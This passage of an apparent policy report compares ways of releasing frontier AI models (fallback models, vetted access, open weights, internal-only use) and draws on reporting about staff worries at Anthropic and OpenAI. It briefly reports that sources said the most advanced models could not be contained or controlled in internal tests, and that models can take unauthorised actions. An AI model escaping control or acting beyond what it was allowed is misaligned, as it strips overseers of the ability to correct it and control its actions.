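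Anthropic can also replace the fallback by itself, as it did for biology requests. Removing the export modes, by contrast, required thousands of server operators to act, and some took years. Companies that connect their own software to Fable 5 can avoid the problem by not setting up a fallback.

### Alternatives to a reduced release

A developer can reserve its new model for approved users and sell everyone else only an older one, as Anthropic did between April and June 2026. Someone who gets past the older model's safeguards gains only that model's capabilities, which open-weight rivals will soon match. But everyone who wants the newer model for harmless work has to wait. Fable 5's classifiers did not affect most sessions, so withholding the model entirely would have restricted customers far more. A competitor with looser standards might also have taken those customers.

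Vetted access can be a temporary stage. According to Mantell and Stewart, Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners on 30 September and to the public on 13 October. Z.ai's delay for GLM-5.3 was about as long. Two weeks is enough to test the safeguards to some extent, but not to repair thousands of flaws. The DeepLearning.AI article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's approach with that of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register for access to the models that are best at exploiting flaws.

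Z.ai argued that lasting restrictions leave out small security teams and the developers of open-source software that many companies depend on. This is a fair criticism of who gets early access. Publishing the weights helps those groups but gives attackers the same tool on the same day, so vetting small teams faster would be better.

The most restrictive choice short of halting training is to keep a model inside the company. Citing more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in November that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Faisal (2026) summarized her report in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can*, writing that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use,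 offer narrower products to limited groups or stop training more powerful ones.

Keeping a model internal prevents customers from misusing it and rivals from distilling it through ordinary accounts, but it also denies outside defenders the head start that Glasswing members had. In response to the report, Anthropic said that the company might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The second point is sound, because some of the report's sources said the companies had been unable to contain or control the most advanced models even in internal tests. Thieves could also still steal the weights.

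The older cases offer little guidance on AI models that take unauthorised actions. A 40-bit browser or a slowed chip could do harm only if someone used it, so withholding it from that person was enough to prevent the harm. An AI model that takes unauthorised actions can do harm while its developer is still testing it.
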